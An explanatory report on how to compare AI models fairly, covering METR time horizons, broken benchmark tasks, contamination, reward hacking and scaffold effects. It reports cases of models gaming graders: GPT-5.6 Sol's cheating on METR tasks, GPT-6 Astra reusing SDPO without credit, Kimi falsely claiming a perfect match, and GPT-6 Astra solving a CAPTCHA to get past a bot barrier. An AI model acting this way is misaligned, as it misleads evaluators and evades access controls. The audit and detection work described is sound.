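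Random errors are harder to dismiss, because they affect the strongest models most. An analysis of the human times in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times therefore probably include many overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Models released before Claude Opus 4.5 were hardly affected.

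A few tasks can also favour one model. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at optimisation problems. Either way, the ratio of its horizon to another model's depends on whether these few tasks are included.

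When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. A model can therefore do at least as well as another on every task and still have a shorter estimated horizon.

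Giving all models the same slope largely fixes this. METR found that a common slope also predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures. But with a common slope, the horizon has no advantage over an ordinary score for ranking models, although the human times make the result easier to picture. The fit chooses each model's horizon so that the model's predicted weighted average pass rate equals its actual one. If two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted average therefore always has the longer horizon.

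A ranking on METR's suites also applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa reports fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Often two models' time horizons cannot be compared because at least one has not been published. As of May 2026, METR had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it judged the model "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) based that judgement primarily on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. That evidence may be enough to detect a large improvement but would be weak for a small one, particularly since some of it came from the model's developer.

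### What critics object to

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The task topics were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other benchmarks. The critic who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues in a later reply that those other benchmarks share METR's faults, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

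Kwa agrees that the suite is small but maintains that the long-run trend is solid. The earlier data support that view, since a twofold error matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours. But the long-run trend doesn't help anyone compare two models from 2025, because that comparison depends heavily on the 14 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios between time horizons mean equal improvements. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better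 one is than another. A ranking may be enough for choosing a model, but a vendor who calls a model "twice as capable" because its horizon is twice as long needs more evidence.

Critics also disagree about whether METR's figures are too high or too low. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A commenter on that post replies that METR fits its curve to actual passes and failures, which already include this variation, so the variation shows up as a shallower slope. The reply is more convincing, because when METR tried other reasonable curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%. If the objection were right, they should have fallen.

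*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes accounting for human failures by measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. This would be a fairer comparison with people if the testers' failures reflected the difficulty of the tasks. But Kwa says they often failed for unrelated reasons, which makes people look less reliable than they are and models look better by comparison.

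The most important practical objection is that real work is harder for agents than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. Naam estimates the best 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

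Part of this gap arises because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR never measured it. METR's longest measured horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it would be around five and a half hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times.

A 27-fold gap is still very large, but METR's findings make it less surprising. If OpenAI's figure reflects how long its own engineers would take, their familiarity with the code could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This supports using horizons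 to track progress, but not to predict how much of an office's work an agent can do.

Internal data like OpenAI's are better for that purpose. But each company's figure comes from its own staff's work, so the difference between 12 and 9 minutes does not show that OpenAI's models are better than Google's.

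## Checking that a pass means the task was done

Pass rates, partial credit and time horizons all depend on a grader, which sometimes fails a run that completed the task or passes one that didn't. These errors distort a comparison of two models most when they affect one model more than the other.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and model A really completes 60 of them while model B completes 50. On 20 of the tasks, broken tests reject every solution. If those 20 are as hard as the rest, A scores 48 and B scores 40, so both scores are too low but A still leads.

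Now suppose each of the 20 faulty tests rejects only programs that lack a function with a particular name, and the instructions never give that name. Model A's programs don't use the required names, so it still scores 48. Model B was trained on the original programs and reproduces the names, so it keeps all 50 of its passes. Model B now leads by two points, although it completes fewer of the tasks and both models faced the same tests.

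More generally, let s be the chance that the grader passes finished work and f the chance that it passes unfinished work. A model that really completes a share c of the tasks has an expected score of

cs + (1 − c)f

If s and f are the same for both models, the expected gap is (c_A − c_B)(s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true lead of ten points shrinks to eight, which is harder to detect but doesn't change the order. The order can reverse only if s or f differs between the models, as s did in the example (0.8 for A and 1 for B).

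### Broken tasks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how a tester can search for broken tasks. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on Codex inspected each program, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

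OpenAI found four kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict about details that the instructions left open, some instructions omitted requirements that hidden tests checked, and some instructions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test required two. These three faults make a grader fail good work. The fourth is tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An audit by agents alone may therefore miss many undeserved passes.

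OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had recommended the benchmark less than five months earlier, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons it stopped. The company audited 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

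About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, was probably close to the highest a model could fairly get. The 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing.

Neither audit shows whether repairing the tasks would change the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair, even though the benchmark's creators had checked them extensively before release. In 57% of the 28, the instructions didn't match the tests. Another fault, found in 43%, was that something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

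Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A line fitted to the results predicts that an agent with 60% on the old version would gain about 4.5 points. But Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than predicted and rose three places, while Codex with GPT-5.4 gained less than predicted. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve whether or not the tests work. Broken tasks therefore lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, and they can easily determine which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

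Deleting suspect tasks takes less work than repairing them, but it can have larger effects. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard without the tasks its audit flagged. Two entries used Claude Opus 4.6 in different scaffolds. One led the other 81.8% to 74.7% before the deletions and trailed it 88.2% to 88.4% afterward. Some of the original seven-point lead may have reflected a real difference in performance, because deleting a task also removes any such difference on it.

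### Tests that accept wrong work

Existing tests often miss wrong solutions because they were written to check one particular fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified in two steps. They found code that mattered to each fix but that no test had run, and had a language model write tests for it. They then had the model write plausible but wrong fixes, and used any that still passed to design more tests. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, about one in five.

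The losses were uneven enough to change the winner. The leading agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-place agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved into first. The original leader had a higher f in the formula because more of its wrong solutions had been counted as passes.

Tests written by a model can be too strict. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on details of the original human fix and by discarding any that the human fix failed. Even so, some of the errors the tests caught are small. Twenty-five solutions to one task failed because they did not first convert a password to text. This is a bug, but it matters only if someone supplies a password in another form, so a customer might never encounter it.

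How many undeserved passes testers find also depends on how thoroughly they check. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project of the same kind, strengthened the tests for only ten of the 500 tasks, according to Yu and colleagues. It found 169 wrong solutions that had passed, and the top two agents' scores fell from 55% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

Newer benchmarks have the same weakness to differing degrees. *Veritas* (2026) tested their official graders on deliberately corrupted outputs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, graders for six of the 66 tasks accepted a defective output. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had at least one confirmed fault, although some of these faults cause graders to reject good work. For example, one grader gives zero for standard commands to a widely used job scheduler. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the graders for 57 of 146 tasks were too weak. Of these, 33 rejected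 an agent that did nothing but accepted a near miss. In the other 24, even an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

These counts show how many graders can make mistakes, not how often a real agent has benefited from one. But six tasks are worth nine points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and only about two tasks separated first place from third in November. A tester who wants to defend a lead that small should at least read the leading models' runs on those six tasks.

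### Contamination

Contamination is a model's exposure to the tasks or their answers, either in training or during the test. For benchmarks built from public software, this exposure usually happens in training, because the bug report, the fix and the release notes describing it are all on the internet, where model developers collect much of their training data.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. One task required an option that the instructions never named, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task description.

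OpenAI showed that each of the three models had seen some tasks, but not that contamination affected them equally. Its evidence is enough to distrust the benchmark but not to correct any model's score. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, because they knew things the instructions left out, as in the example with 100 tasks. An unfair test has little effect on the comparison when no model knows the answer, but it favors a model that remembers it.

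*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, shows how a task that is uncontaminated for one model can be contaminated for the next. In its test, an agent must invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. The study compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been trained on the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

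GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed recall of its details. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory.

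The test measured invention in the older models but recall in the newer ones, so GPT-6 Astra's better result doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at inventing methods. Recall did not guarantee success either, since Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

The second way an agent can pass without doing the task is by having access to the answers during the run. The Terminal-Bench team reports that the most common loophole in version 2.0 was agents finding solutions online, because the tasks are public and the agents have internet access. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report eight cases in which an agent found a web-research benchmark's answers. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that a scaffold distributed with tau-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples, and they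 had to exclude that scaffold from their analysis.

Testers can reduce the risk that a model saw the tasks during training by using private tasks or tasks newer than both models' training data. OpenAI also recommends putting public benchmarks behind a password and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter any page containing it out of their training data. The canary string works only if developers do this filtering.

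Comparing scores on old public tasks with scores on new private ones can reveal contamination. Suppose model A falls from 70% on the old tasks to 50% on the new ones, while model B falls only from 66% to 60%. If the new tasks were simply harder, both scores would normally fall by similar amounts. A's much larger fall suggests that it had been exposed to some of the old answers, or at least that its lead does not carry over to unfamiliar work.

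### Passing the tests without being usable

A model can pass sound tests without cheating and still produce a solution that nobody wants. METR tried to measure this by asking maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written changes. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

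Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the automated test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

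METR cautions that this does not prove a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections for poor style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, and the models are now more than a year old. So the 24 points are better treated as a general warning about automated scores than as a correction to subtract from a current model's result.

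For comparing models, the reasons for rejection are more useful than the average gap. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality, and that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. The automated tests could not detect either difference. A team that has to maintain the code could reasonably choose a model other than the one with the most passes, although METR reviewed only about 60 passing changes from each of these three models.

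METR found far fewer problems than OpenAI did in the same benchmark, but the two findings are compatible. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such changes covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one task. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had chosen tasks that o3 kept failing, and METR had not. METR's standard for valid work was also higher, because a maintainer can reject a change that works.

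### Reward hacking and what trajectories reveal

*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, defines reward hacking as "pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work". Its auditors allow agents to reuse public methods and code, as an engineer would, but not to recover hidden answers or interfere with the grading. They record false claims of success separately, because an agent can misreport its work without interfering with the grading.

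The Terminal-Bench team distinguishes reward hacking by an agent from cheating by the people who submit it, such as changing the benchmark or giving the agent information about particular tasks. It has found both on its leaderboard. Submissions must now include the trajectory of every passing run, and a second agent reads them all. A run with reward hacking scores zero, though the submitter can appeal. If the submitters cheated, the team removes the whole submission.

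The grader usually looks only at the finished output, so testers have to read the record of what the agent did to detect reward hacking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 research trajectories that contain known hacks, most of which the researchers planted. The median trajectory is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. Nobody could read thousands of these carefully, so testers use language models to find suspicious runs and have people judge them.

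When METR estimates time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs. Several people then review those runs and agree on any score changes before METR fits its curve.

Kapoor and colleagues used a similar method on 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks. They gave a language model written descriptions of the behaviour to look for, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found shortcuts, but also many failures that were not clearly the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Testers who read only the passing trajectories to look for cheating would miss these failures.

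Automatic detection appears to work fairly well when the evidence is in the record. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human auditors on 90 runs of another benchmark. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating, and missed the other because a crucial file was not in the trajectory. The detection rate does not measure false alarms, so people still need to check each flag.

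The detection method should also treat models equally. *OWE-Bench* counts a run as an attempted exploit only if the agent's commands show that purpose. Its auditors may use the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never require it. Some models reveal far more of their reasoning than others, and an audit that relied on it would penalise the models that reveal more.

### How re-scoring changes a comparison

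Once a tester has found reward hacking, the rule for scoring it can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. The estimated 50% horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
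|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not meaningful on this suite |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the same suite, so GPT-5.6 Sol was either roughly level with it or far ahead, depending on which rule is used. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

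Counting hacks as failures is usually the best main rule, because the agent did not follow the instructions. It can underestimate capability, since the model might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the runs removed all of the data for several long tasks that were most informative to METR about Sol's limits. Counting hacks as successes measures only how easy the tests are to fool. Closing the loophole and running both models again is better when there is money for it.

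Benchmark publishers sometimes replace the whole test instead, which makes the effect of the hacking harder to isolate. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions instead of working them out. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

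VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, found the copying in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but not in most other models. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark. Copying by Claude can't have lowered GPT-5.5's score, so it does not explain Codex's 11-point rise. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests, and did much better on the replacement. The new ranking therefore reflects both the removal of a loophole and a change of tasks. The index has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists neither SWE-bench Pro nor DeepSWE among the three benchmarks in version 2.1.

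Some developers now audit their own results. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside found that all four agentic benchmarks it used were open to reward hacking to some degree. Poolside closed one of the loopholes before running its models, sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, and then checked the runs with an automatic judge and human reviewers. They found no significant reward hacking. This makes Poolside's scores more credible, but they are not directly comparable with a rival's published scores if those come from the unrepaired version.

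### An audit procedure

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist that separates task validity from outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent with the right ability can pass it and an agent without that ability can't. An outcome is valid if the grade shows whether the agent did the work. The steps below check both, in roughly the order that wastes the least money.

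1. Run the reference solution through the grader and confirm that it gets full marks. Then submit nothing, followed by a plausible wrong answer, and confirm that both fail. Run the reference solution again on the day of the test, because a software update can break a task without warning.

2. Have a language model compare each task's instructions with its tests, and have a person decide about every task it flags. When Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated workflow with the final list of repairs, it had found 20 of the 28 faulty tasks and raised 15 false alarms. That is good enough to save a reviewer time but not to replace one.

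3. Compare the date of each task with the end of each model's training data. Report results separately for tasks that either model could have seen. Close off access to the answers during the run, preferably without blocking the ordinary documentation that a person would use.

4. Write down what counts as reward hacking, and how to score it, before looking at any results. Put the prohibition in the instructions for both models. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so a difference in wording could create a difference in scores.

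5. Run the models and save every trajectory, including the failures. Use the same automatic judge on all of them, and remove the models' names before people review the flagged runs.

6. Read in full the runs on tasks that one model passed and the other failed, since these produce the gap between the scores. Then read a random sample of the remaining passes. If 60 randomly chosen passes contain no undeserved ones, the true rate is probably below 5%. That is reassuring about a 20-point lead but not about a two-point lead.

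7. If people will have to use the output, ask some of them to review a sample from each model without knowing its source. Mix in human work that somebody has already accepted, as METR did, to see how strict the reviewers are.

8. Repair the faulty tasks and rerun both models on them, not just the one that lost. Calculate the gap with hacked runs as failures and again without them, and with doubtful tasks included and excluded. If the leader changes from one version to another, publish all the versions and do not name a winner.

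## How much the scaffold changes the score

Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by running one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Published results range from no detectable difference to about 30 percentage points. In one study, which of two leading models scored higher depended on the scaffold. In another, changing the scaffold altered about as many results as running the same agent a second time. The studies used different tasks, scaffolds and models, which explains much of the disagreement.

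### Two models that change places

Li and colleagues paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, then added Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, for 66 combinations in all. PI, the leanest of the four shared scaffolds, gives the model only four tools, while DeepSeek Harness gives it 26. OpenHands is an open-source platform that works with models from many vendors. openJiuwen is a framework and not a finished product, so Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its parts. Every scaffold requested high reasoning effort and otherwise ran mostly on its default settings. On the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4 that don't need a high-end graphics processor, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had these results:

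| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) | Claude, cost per task | GPT, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 | $12.93 | $5.40 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 | $19.19 | $11.07 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 | $17.82 | $19.94 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 | $20.28 | $4.66 |
| Native (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 | $12.38 | $4.61 |

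Claude had 36 passes in OpenHands but 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra had seven more in PI than in OpenHands. A company that tested both models only in OpenHands would have chosen Claude, even though testing only in PI would have made GPT-6 Astra look twice as good.

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so luck accounts for some of these gaps. But the pattern repeats on their other two benchmarks, ALE-CLI and TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks). On all three, Claude does best relative to GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and worst in PI, which is unlikely to be chance.

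The native scaffolds had a mixed record. Claude Code beat Claude's best alternative by 3.5 points on TUA-Bench and 1.1 on ALE-CLI, but lost to OpenHands by 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score, trailing the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Comparing against the best of four alternatives is slightly unfair to the native scaffolds, because the highest of four scores partly reflects luck. The native scaffold beat the average of the four in five of the six comparisons and trailed it by only 0.6 points in the sixth. A vendor's own scaffold therefore looks like a sensible default for these two models, even if it often isn't the best.

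DeepSeek's own scaffold gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest score of the four on both TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. It gave the model its highest score on Terminal-Bench, but the model still solved only six of 63 tasks.

Spending more didn't reliably help either. GPT-6 Astra cost more than four times as much in DeepSeek Harness as in PI and solved five fewer tasks. Claude cost the most in PI, where it did worst, so each solved task cost about $67, compared with $23 in OpenHands. On ALE-CLI, though, PI was Claude's cheapest scaffold at $3.27 a task, while Claude Code was the most expensive at $5.76 and scored four points higher.

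### How a scaffold loses a run

To find out why scores changed, Li and colleagues compared ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They recorded 192 moments when something visibly went wrong and the agent could have acted on it. In 180 of them, the model responded without prompting from the scaffold. Diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix worked in 116 of 133 cases. The models were good at repairing errors they could see, so success depended a lot on whether the scaffold showed them the error and left them time to fix it.

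PI's shell, for example, has no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench waited for a hung command until the deadline. The other scaffolds stop hung commands by default. GPT-6 Astra largely avoids the problem because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in PI. This is probably one reason it does so well in such a bare scaffold.

One weakness of OpenHands is that it ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, although this saves money if the model really is stuck. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, and only one scored above zero. Forty-eight were Kimi K3 runs, in which the model repeatedly sent requests to edit a file without including the new content. On one task about a payments system, Kimi had finished its design when it sent the same faulty edit request four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi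 had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi avoided the error when using it. Kimi also scored highest with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model's reply hits the maximum length. PI ends the run. openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed scored above zero. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that another scaffold, OpenCode, also let runs end on a cut-off reply. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue, scored about eight points higher than OpenCode on the same 445 tasks. The cut-offs probably explain only part of that gap. When Liu and Han raised the length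 limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts, an increase that could be due to chance.

All of these problems arise when a scaffold's defaults don't suit how a particular model behaves. A missing time limit barely matters if the model sets its own, and a rule against repetition is harmless if the model rarely sends malformed requests. A scaffold can therefore help one model and hurt another without being better or worse overall.

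These mechanisms explain Kimi's results better than Claude's. The 34 blocked runs are spread over two benchmarks and several models, so they are unlikely to account for most of the 17 passes that Claude lost. The scaffold was also not the main cause of some of Kimi's failures. In 25 of its 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench, the connection to the model provider broke during a reply. Li and colleagues count these as failures, arguing that a sturdier scaffold would have recovered, but the gap might have been smaller if the connection had been more reliable.

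The openJiuwen scaffold reminds the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes, but this reminder did not decide the result in any of the pairs that Li and colleagues read. In one task, Kimi had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It made the measured error disappear by comparing frame 60 from its own model with frame 40 from the console. After the reminder, it repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

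A scaffold can also raise a model's score by getting it to do something many companies would prefer it didn't. During a TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and passed the task.

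### Other large effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports a gap between scaffolds slightly larger than the 27 points between Claude's best and worst on Terminal-Bench. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require them to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Starace pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before the data came in. Five models attempted 139 questions, at two levels of difficulty, three times in each of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it gets any tools.

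On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's web tools. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls from 28 points to 14. In a third analysis, limited to questions that every combination completed at least once, the gap was also close to 14 points.

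The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. In Starace's regression, the two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points for that model. But tools can't explain every difference between scaffolds, because on the easier questions Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% when it had to plan first, clearly below its score with the planner, actor and rater, which used the same tools.

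The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more kinds of work, with nine benchmarks across coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues built it because existing results were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold. Their software accepts any agent that can take a task and return an answer, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and logs every model call and its cost. They used it for 21,730 runs of nine models, which cost about $40,000.

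Most models on the leaderboard ran in a scaffold designed for the specific benchmark. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues also tried a generalist scaffold, which stays the same across benchmarks. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was usually cheaper. On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so testing with only one of them would have favoured one company's models.

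An often-repeated comparison from the leaderboard involves two agents whose accuracy differed by two points but whose costs differed ninefold. Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

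Gundlach and colleagues claim that, after adjusting for price, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Stronger models usually cost more to run, so the adjustment probably removes part of the difference between models. They also caution that their results depend on the generalist scaffold they used as a baseline, in which the model must write Python code for every action. They add that some specialist scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere.

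*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well two different scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Across the leaderboard's benchmarks, the estimates ran from 0.15 to 0.85. Rankings of complete agents, with each model tied to its scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or higher. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a ranking of models alone by no more than about 0.1, because the tasks would still run in the same few scaffolds.

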